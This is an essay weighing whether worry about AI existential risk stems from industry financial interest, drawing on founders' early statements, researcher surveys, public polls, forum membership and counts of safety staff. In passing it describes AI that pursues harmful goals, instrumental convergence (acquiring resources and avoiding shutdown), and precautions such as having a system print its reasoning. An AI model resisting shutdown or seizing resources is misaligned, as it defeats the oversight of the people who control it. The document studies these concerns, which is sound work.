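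Amodei's remarks at the meeting were less like his recent warnings than Alexander's summary suggests. He spent much of the meeting doubting Yudkowsky's warnings. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and then, once it is powerful enough, covers the universe with smiley faces. Amodei thought this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that understood in detail what makes people smile was unlikely to have such a crude goal. He also suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would misunderstand the world and fail before they could do much damage, so AI might tend to be safe if it worked at all. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

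Amodei did accept that an AI could in principle pursue a goal such as making paperclips even if that harmed humanity. He proposed precautions, such as limiting how much a system remembers between steps and having it print out its reasoning, and he wanted academics to work on the problem. The transcript shows that he took the danger seriously enough to debate it at length when he had nothing to gain, but not that he already believed what he says now.

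Amodei also raised an objection that critics now make to Anthropic. Yudkowsky thought that other people reasoned badly about friendly AI, and Karnofsky and Amodei pressed him on what he could do that academics could not. Amodei called his answer circular, because they were still debating whether friendly AI deserved to be a field. A similar question arises when a lab says that AI is extremely dangerous and that the lab can be trusted to build it carefully.

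Musk had already invested in AI companies when he warned about AI in 2014, so Alexander is wrong to say that he first spoke about AI safety "before he had any business ventures in AI". Alexander quotes Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Musk said this at MIT on 24 October 2014, in the same answer in which he called AI probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). In August he had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* In June he had warned of a Terminator-like outcome on CNBC, in an interview about his investments. Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk* that he had put money into both DeepMind and Vicarious.

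Musk held shares in AI companies before any of these warnings. He told CNBC that he wasn't after a return and just liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". He later told Vanity Fair, in an interview quoted by Inverse, that his stake in DeepMind gave him "more visibility" into how fast the technology was improving. Both explanations come from Musk, and he presumably made a profit when Google bought DeepMind. But they fit the story about Hassabis, in which Musk became afraid before he invested. The audience member at MIT had asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual*, and fourteen months later he was co-chairman of OpenAI.

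Alexander quotes Altman accurately. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second part, published in early March 2015, he asked governments to regulate it. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, he thought, the law might require them to work on computers cut off from any network and let outsiders review parts of the code. He also wanted "lots of funding" for groups that complied. Altman had no lab then and thought superhuman machines were probably decades away, though such rules could suit an established lab, and his critics might read the post as preparation for starting one.

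Alexander counts ten months between this post and OpenAI, which is correct for the public announcement, but the plan was older. On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a project at Y Combinator and said they would support all regulation. The email, which became public in the two men's later lawsuit, shortens the gap between the blog post and the first known plan for a company to about three months. A few days after the email, Altman joked, in a line Alexander quotes, that AI would most likely end the world but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime.

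### Shared sources, and advice that the founders ignored

These three men did not reach their opinions independently. Musk's concern came partly from Hassabis, and Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's book. Altman ended his second post by thanking the people who had read his drafts, including Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (then MIRI's executive director) and "especially Dario". Three of the five people at the 2013 meeting had therefore commented on the post that Alexander cites as a separate example. The statements are good evidence that each man was worried by 2015, but they are closer to one warning than to three independent ones.

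Some of the people who had persuaded these founders disagreed with what they did next. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the founding of OpenAI, that the idea "seemed foolish and likely to increase danger". They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. They wrote this account years afterwards, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, and produced no letter or recording from the time. Alexander, who now defends the same founders against the charge of plotting, criticized OpenAI publicly six days after its launch. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared OpenAI's plan to share AI widely with sending every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb.

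Altman remembers MIRI's influence differently. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Both accounts could be true. Someone convinced by Yudkowsky that superhuman AI was possible and enormously dangerous could conclude that he should build it before someone less careful did.

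### How concern led to stakes

AI companies did not invent concern about AI risk, since Good published his argument 45 years before DeepMind existed. But the early record also weakens the claim that the concern came from outside critics. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine, and Yudkowsky set out to make one. Neither could have criticised the large AI companies, which did not exist yet.

The dates also don't show why companies talk about the danger today. One reader of Grace's post agreed that nobody had invented AI risk as marketing, but could not "immediately say no" when considering whether companies were using it that way. Another argued that AI risk is an unusually good subject for a chief executive because, unlike ordinary hype, it doesn't sound self-serving. This reader added that most heads of AI companies would avoid the subject if it only harmed their business, though selection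 might also explain why they don't.

In 2013 Amodei doubted several of MIRI's scenarios, and in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. He had acquired a very large stake in between, and either its influence on his judgement or the improvement he saw in the technology could explain the change. AI has improved enough since 2015, when Altman was impressed that neural networks could write captions for photographs, to give anyone following it reasons to revise an opinion. Altman seems to have moved in the other direction, at least before Congress. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that his 2023 testimony listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns but left out the threat to human existence.

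The clearest causal link in these documents is from concern about AI to a stake in it. Musk bought into DeepMind after Hassabis alarmed him. Altman proposed what became OpenAI because he thought no one could stop AI and did not want Google to have it first. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it gave neither man shares, but it put both in the industry. Anthropic's founders also worried about safety before they had their shares.

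Not everyone who invested alongside Musk did so out of worry. He put money into Vicarious in March 2014, as did Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher, according to Sciencetech Blog (2014). Musk said he wanted to keep watch on a dangerous technology, but two years later Zuckerberg was calling the fear of an AI takeover hysterical. One reader of *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of Musk's CNBC interview, thought Musk's reasons would not change the investment's effects: "Good intentions don't leak value into the consequences of your acts."

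## Surveys that compare people inside and outside the industry

The early record covers a few dozen people, many of whom knew one another. Finding out who worries about AI now requires surveying thousands of people. AI Impacts, the research project Katja Grace leads, has done this four times since 2016.

For the latest wave of its survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after the survey team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

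The team asked some respondents how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The average answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. Other respondents got one of two narrower versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 published AI researchers who answered, or about 760 people, put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

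The researchers' answers varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of them said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, up to 100%. He concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to rely on. That is a fair objection to citing the 10% as a measurement of the danger. It matters less for the question of who is worried, since the spread shows that a large part of the field is worried and a large part isn't. One of his readers added that some researchers who gave low forecasts may have assumed that governments will step in, in which case a low number wouldn't show that they are unworried.

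| Wave | Researchers who answered | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about the chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that researchers' median answer was 5%, compared with 20% for an extremely good effect. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported 5% again on the same question, and noted that another team got 2% with similar wording.

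In 2016 OpenAI was a new non-profit with nothing to sell. By October 2023 it had released ChatGPT and investors were putting billions of dollars into AI companies, yet the median hadn't moved. If concern grew with the companies' valuations, it should have risen substantially over those seven years. The median did double over the next fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, but that makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and people tend to choose round numbers when asked for a probability, so a small change of opinion can double the median. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so the two groups of respondents may differ. And the researchers had brought their forecasts of very capable machines forward by five years, which is a reason to worry more whether or not they own shares.

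The 2024 answers are also relevant to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. According to Portfolio, 83% of the researchers thought that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. At least across the field as a whole, worry about catastrophe has not displaced other worries. The researchers disagreed about which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

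### Academics and industry researchers

The direct comparison between people inside and outside the industry comes from the older wave of the survey, in October 2023. The results appeared three months later in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and in a journal in October 2025. Answering criticisms of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that academics and people in industry each gave a median probability of at least 5% for extinction or something like it. The academics' median was therefore no lower than that of the whole sample, which was 5% on the main question.

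Without the industry employees, the typical answer would still be at least 5%. This counts against the corporate-interest claim. If money from AI companies produced most of the concern, university employees should have given much lower numbers than industry employees, perhaps close to zero.

Comparing people inside and outside the industry doesn't settle whether financial interest drives concern about AI risk, because the people with the strongest motive to exaggerate are the hardest to find in the sample. The corporate-interest claim is about frontier labs, while "industry" includes every company that employs someone who publishes on AI. A researcher who improves an online shop's recommendations gains nothing when the head of Anthropic frightens people. The survey team thinks frontier-lab staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 wave, because the labs have been publishing less and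 less at the conferences it drew on. The 2023 wave drew on the same conferences.

A median can also hide small groups, so staff at frontier labs could be far more frightened than everyone else without changing the published figure. Suppose 100 people from industry answer and five of them work at frontier labs. If those five changed their answers from 0% to 90%, the new median would be the answer five places higher in the ranking, which may well also be 5% because so many people give that answer.

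Many AI faculty have worked for Big Tech or received money from it, which also blurs the comparison on the academic side. Hiscott's tobacco comparison suggests that such ties make academics sound less worried, but if the ties made them exaggerate the danger, their median estimate of 5% is less independent than it looks. The medians alone are not enough to determine which effect the ties have.

Some evidence covers lab staff in particular, mostly how fast they expect AI to improve. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics among them more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers. Portfolio mentions a similar gap in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of forecasts, where the median expert expects much less progress than the heads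 of the leading labs do. The corporate-interest claim predicts gaps in this direction, since a lab profits when investors think its technology is about to improve rapidly. But expecting rapid progress is different from fearing it, and 20 of the 25 people interviewed, including both academics and lab researchers, named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

A large survey of frontier-lab staff would help, but it couldn't settle whether financial stakes drive concern about AI risk, because Anthropic, for one, attracts people who are already worried about it. To settle that, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again some years later, or survey staff who had sold their shares.

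Comparing experts with the public gives clearer evidence against the idea that concern about AI comes from the people who make a living from it. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults in general. This evidence is only indirect, because the question covered all of AI's effects, including those on jobs and schools, and not just the risk of catastrophe.

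### Objections to the researcher surveys

The most common criticism of AI Impacts' work is that too few people respond. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that only 15% of the people invited had taken part, and that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened a survey about its future. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the median estimate of risk is too high.

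Grace replies in the FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. She also argues that people unconcerned about AI risk had little chance to avoid the survey on purpose, because the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Her team offered $50 for a completed questionnaire. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the extinction question. Even if the 5% who quit were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped that question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was 5%, the same as the reported median.

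Grace's best evidence comes from people with no particular interest in the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median was again 5%. Committed campaigners would not have put themselves in that group, so they can't have produced that number. Only about 10% of the sample called the topic a particular interest, which she treats as an upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

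Some bias remains. Women answered at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia also answered less often, but they gave higher estimates of the danger, so their underrepresentation lowers the median. In the 2024 wave, the team invited people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Only twelve did so, out of tens of thousands, and two of them said they declined partly because they disliked what such surveys are used for. Grace's detailed checks all concern the 2023 wave, and the response has since fallen by a third, so the checks support the newer figures less firmly.

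A rough calculation shows how much the bias could matter. Suppose that in December 2024 researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest. Then the 51% of respondents who gave such answers would represent 34% of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would represent 26%. Either bias would lower the headline figure substantially but still leave thousands of AI researchers, most of them in ordinary jobs, who think the danger is serious. The bias could hide a real difference between academics and industry only if it were stronger in universities than in companies, and it is hard to see why it would be.

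The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In 2023 the main version asked about the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from any cause connected with AI, at any time. Of the two narrower versions, one asked only about disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced systems, and the other only about the next hundred years. One of these narrower versions had a median of 10%, higher than the main version's, even though part of a risk can't be likelier than the whole. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the inconsistency shows that the group's estimates are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

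Survey answers about extinction risk may also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues reminded people of very unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. Grace replies that only one experiment has produced this effect, and that someone who means one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, when asked for a percentage. She adds that people who have thought a great deal about the subject give similar or higher answers than others, whereas she would expect reflection to lower inflated figures. Those are reasonable points, but until somebody repeats the experiment on AI researchers, nobody knows how many of them would stand by their 5%.

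Tim van Erven, who works on machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, came to regret taking part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American in early 2024 that the questions focused on human extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. Grace concedes part of this. Because the questions combine extinction with "disempowerment", nobody knows how much of the 5% represents everyone dying. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things. Her position on the order of the questions is stronger, since half the respondents had to consider misinformation, inequality and dictatorship before extinction came up even as an example.

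A larger survey gives van Erven some support. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025 to name their main concern in their own words, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still spend most days worrying about deepfakes. Grace points out that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, well below that of her own. Even so, the 3% figure is some evidence against the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

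Publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't qualify someone to predict humanity's future, and Grace agrees that the researchers' forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are worth having anyway, because people often used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the public could fairly have taken comfort from that if it had been true. The researchers' skill at forecasting hardly matters to the dispute about motives. Even if they are all wrong about the danger, their answers are still reliable evidence that they are worried, and most of them have nothing to gain by saying so.

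Grace also responds to the suspicion that she might bias the results to please her funders, which would give her an indirect stake in what the survey finds. She says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she doesn't need to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias in order to produce a biased result. The first argument is weaker than the second, since funding may be easy to find precisely because donors like what the surveys show.

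### Concern among people who know the arguments

Employment explains little of the difference between worried and unworried researchers, at least in the 2023 data. Familiarity with the arguments may explain more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of AI safety and their reactions to its main claims. They tended to fall into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

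Sceptics may be less worried about AI because they haven't read enough about it, as people who do worry may be inclined to think. It is just as possible that people who find the subject silly never bother to learn its vocabulary, while frightened people read a lot about it. Karpf would presumably add that a person who knows the term has probably spent time among the Rationalists and picked up their opinions. A sample of 111 can't distinguish these explanations, but none of them has much to do with pay.

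People who choose to attend an event about AI risk give far higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a questionnaire before a meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%. These respondents have given their careers to the problem, so their answers don't show how common such beliefs are among other people. The results also include only those who agreed to let others see their answers.

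*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a still higher average from the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the discussion began, their average answer to a version of Grace's main question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly, adding that AI development continues "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed, but most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. The Harvard audience was about as far from the average AI researcher as any group in these surveys, and there is no reason to think many of them owned a stake in OpenAI.

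Critics who know the AI safety world mainly through its conferences and websites will overestimate how frightened experts are. They may then look to money for an explanation, although self-selection is enough to explain what they see. The same caution applies to small surveys in the press. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a questionnaire that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent to 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, who disagreed about almost everything. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. They are paid by a Swedish university, which doesn't fit well with the claim that corporate interests drive concern, but they are colleagues and may well have influenced one another.

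Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the website Cybernews carried out in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems to develop more slowly, and about 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, and the researchers responded three weeks after the heads of the largest labs had called for a slower pace, so some may have been reacting to the news.

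### What the public thinks, and where it got the idea

Polls of the public avoid the problem of financial stakes, since hardly any respondents work for an AI company. Many Americans own a little Google or Nvidia stock through a retirement fund, but nobody has suggested that this causes their concern. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. In the survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. The total, 63%, is very close to the 64% that David Shor found in the same month. Trump voters and Harris voters were equally likely to think that destruction was almost certain. Among all respondents, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

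Judged by prevalence alone, these figures would nearly refute the corporate-interest claim, because far more worried people are truck drivers and teachers than Anthropic employees. But the pollsters asked their questions in the same week that Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were widely covered in the news. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets the Politico poll as showing that most Americans believe what AI leaders tell them about the power of their own technology. On that reading, the public has no financial stake of its own but is repeating the opinion of people who do.

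An older poll makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. In it, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. A majority was worried eleven months before the September warnings. The later figures are about ten points higher, but the questions differ too much to show a rise. Someone who sees a "moderate" risk of destruction in the Politico poll might have answered "not very likely" to YouGov.

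However, the older poll can't rule out earlier influence. By October 2025, the heads of the labs had been giving interviews about extinction for more than two years, beginning with the statement of May 2023. The public had also been watching films about murderous computers for half a century, and millions of people had talked to a chatbot and could form their own impression. A simple percentage can't separate these causes, but pollsters could do so by showing the same warning to two random groups, telling one that it came from the head of a lab and the other that it came from a professor, and comparing how their opinions changed.

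What people want done about AI is some evidence that they are thinking for themselves. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. Neither sounds like they were repeating the companies' marketing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans were worried about jobs, hopeful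 about science, and on balance in favour of slowing AI down without stopping it. Amodei and Altman were also asking for a slowdown that month, so the public and the labs agreed about pace, though this doesn't show which had influenced the other.

It is also unclear how deep the worry goes. In the YouGov poll, 85% of the people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles calls it strange that people use a technology to draft emails when they think it may wipe them out. Answering a poll has no consequences for the respondent, and a person who says that AI will probably destroy humanity may have thought about it much less than an employee who resigns over it.

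## Who writes on the forums and who employs safety researchers

People who write research papers or long forum posts about AI risk have probably thought about it more than most poll respondents. If frontier-lab employees did most of this writing, the corporate-interest claim would have some support, even though most worried people are ordinary voters. If the outside-critics claim is right, most of the writers work elsewhere and many of them criticise the labs in print. Counting writers by employer can test only the first of these two predictions.

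### How the Alignment Forum works

The team that runs LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, as of 2021 only its roughly 50 to 100 members could post or comment without review. Working professionally on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values, wasn't enough to qualify for membership. The moderators usually offered it only when several existing members were excited about a person's work.

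Everyone else can either submit a post for review and get a decision within three days, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the post to the Forum. Everything new on the Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, as do submissions that the Forum rejects, so LessWrong contains far more. LessWrong describes itself as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making, and many posts there have nothing to do with AI.

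LessWrong's users vote posts up or down, and the site adds up the votes as "karma". Posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page for longer, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. The Forum keeps a separate karma score for its own members. A fairly small group of established researchers therefore decides what gets onto the Forum and has the most say over what is prominent there.

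Some of those researchers work for frontier labs. According to the FAQ, the Forum's members came from seven organisations that support alignment research, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and from their collaborators. A board with representatives of the major alignment organisations oversees important decisions. At one time eight moderators could move a non-member's post over from LessWrong, and three of them (Victoria Krakovna, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo) have worked at DeepMind. Lab employees have therefore had some influence over the Forum, but well short of control.

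Outsiders can find the Alignment Forum's selection of members hard to understand. A researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 papers wrote *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* after being turned down by the moderators in what the post calls a long and opaque process. The researcher warned that the Forum could look like an old boys' club because membership depends so much on trust. The researcher was complaining about the role of academic standing and connections, and didn't accuse the moderators of protecting AI companies.

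The Forum is also a poor place to look for criticism of companies. During its trial period, the team asked 34 early users to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to see eight kinds of post, none of which was criticism of AI companies. Theoretical research of the kind MIRI does scored 4.4, machine-learning research like that of the OpenAI and DeepMind safety teams scored 4.2, and forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive scored 2.2. Readers can't tell from a theorem posted there whether the person who wrote it dislikes OpenAI.

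### Counting the authors by employer

No one seems to have published a count of the Forum's authors by employer. The closest is a 2022 comment on Stephen McAleese's post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. The commenter thought McAleese had counted some people twice, once as Forum authors and once as employees, and went through eight people who wrote top posts that year to show it. One of the eight, Krakovna, worked at a frontier lab. Others worked at MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, the start-up Conjecture, a training programme called MATS and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Neel Nanda was independent, and the commenter didn't know who employed the pseudonymous nostalgebraist.

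We can't estimate the share for the whole Forum from eight popular authors in a single year. They also kept changing employers. Paul Christiano, listed at the Alignment Research Center, had left OpenAI the year before. Nanda had already worked at Anthropic and later joined DeepMind.

The same difficulty affects the Forum's own reading list. AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommends four series of posts and gives the authors' affiliations: two researchers at MIRI, Christiano "of ARC" (the Alignment Research Center), Shah "of DeepMind", and Ngo, "formerly of DeepMind". Going by those labels, Shah is the only lab employee, and he wrote one of the four series. But he wrote it as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Christiano was working at OpenAI when his series appeared on the Forum. Counting by affiliation at the time also gives one series in four, but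 it is Christiano's. Ngo later joined OpenAI and resigned in 2024.

A proper count would first have to settle whether to measure authors, posts or votes. If ten people write 40 posts in a year, and the only lab employee among them writes 16, the labs' share is 10% by author and 40% by post. Weighting the posts by karma would give a third figure, which would partly reflect voters' tastes.

The count should use each author's employer on the day of posting. Former lab staff, who may still own shares, and people whose grants come from investors in the labs each need their own category. Posts with several authors would have to be split among them, and some pseudonymous writers would remain unknown. *AI safety scraping scripts*, the code that McAleese used for his 2022 estimate, already collects the posts, but somebody would have to look up the employers by hand.

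### The LessWrong census

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's users in most years since 2009. The 2024 census had 279 respondents, down from 558 the year before and more than 3,000 in 2016. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open until early January 2026. Its organiser, who works on rationalist meetups and not for LessWrong, planned to publish an analysis later that month.

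Respondents in 2024 were not asked to name an employer. Of those who gave their work status, 40% did for-profit work, 19% were students and 10% worked for non-profits. Only 41 out of 267, or 15%, gave AI as their field of work or study, and it is very unlikely that all 41 worked at frontier labs. A few lab employees may have chosen another category, such as practical programming or law, so 15% isn't a strict upper limit on the share who worked at labs.

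Fewer than a quarter of the LessWrong readers surveyed considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and nearly half said they weren't. Many people evidently read the site for other reasons.

The census covers readers, but the dispute is mostly about writers. About 27% of respondents said that one of their posts had reached the front page. The organiser did not believe this held for users in general, because people who post are also more likely to fill in a survey. He released the individual answers of people who consented, so someone could check whether these writers were more likely than other respondents to work in AI, though the numbers would be small, at 74 people.

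### McAleese's headcount

There is more information about who employs safety researchers than about who writes on the forums. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that about 400 people worked full-time in the field in 2022. He used staff pages, publications and LinkedIn, and asked people who worked at the organisations. He repeated the exercise in September 2025 and arrived at about 1,100. The labs' share can be calculated from the second count's two tables, which cover technical research and other work such as policy, forecasting and campaigning.

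| McAleese's 2025 count | Everyone listed | At frontier labs | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 645 | 90 (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 14% |
| Non-technical work | 489 | 20 (Google DeepMind 10, OpenAI 10) | 4% |
| Both | 1,134 | 110 | 10% |

By McAleese's figures, nine out of ten people who work on AI safety are not employed by a frontier lab, which contradicts the corporate-interest claim's prediction that most would be. They may still have an indirect stake through their funders.

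The numbers are rough. McAleese used Google and an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The technical total includes 25 people in groups that had closed by 2024, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The non-technical table leaves out Anthropic, although the company has policy staff.

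Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's figures. One from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical researchers, where McAleese had counted 10, and noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. He added that a lot of academics do safety research without calling it that, so they don't appear in a list of safety organisations. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader who worked there thought only perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

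Errors in the lab figures matter most. Without the closed groups, the technical table includes 620 people, 530 of them outside the labs. If the labs employed three times as many people as McAleese estimated, they would have 270 out of 800, or 34%. At five times his estimate, they would have 450 out of 980, or 46%. They would reach half only if the true figure were almost six times his estimate.

A newer count makes multiples of that size plausible. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, complained that the labs' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives her total as roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 across his two tables. According to the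 summary, Olson's definition of a safety job is unclear, so her total may include policy staff and people who deal with abusive users as well as alignment researchers.

| Estimate of the labs' safety staff | Labs | Outside the labs | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, technical staff only | 90 | 530 | 15% |
| Three times McAleese's figure | 270 | 530 | 34% |
| Olson's total against outside technical staff | 373 | 530 | 41% |
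| Five times McAleese's figure | 450 | 530 | 46% |
| Olson's total against all outside staff | 373 | 999 | 27% |

The counts in the two rows with Olson's total were made six months apart, and the outside organisations have probably grown too. Even so, the labs' share is more likely to be between a quarter and two-fifths than the tenth that McAleese's tables imply. That is still a minority, but OpenAI alone would have more than twice as many safety workers as the UK's AI Security Institute, the largest outside employer in his tables.

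Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), neither of whom works on alignment, argue in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* that much of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as testing what models can do, writing policy, and designing controls on how models are used. They don't call this a mistake. They also mention "production alignment", which makes current models behave well. A company needs that work to sell a chatbot, whatever its staff think about extinction. If counts of safety staff at labs include many production alignment jobs, they overstate how many worried people the labs employ.

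### Who works with whom

Dividing researchers into insiders and outsiders hides the ties between them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Transformer also found that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends, former colleagues or partners at the labs. Transformer has its own ties to this world, and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

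*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social-science PhD students at Columbia University, tried to map these ties from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students linked any two people who had written a paper together, and made the link weaker the more authors the paper had. The link was 1 for a two-person paper and a quarter for each pair of authors on a 17-person paper.

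More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single co-authorship network. Under 10% had different affiliations on different papers, but these people made up over 60% of the top quarter by "betweenness", a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career. The field seems to depend heavily on people who have worked both inside and outside the labs.

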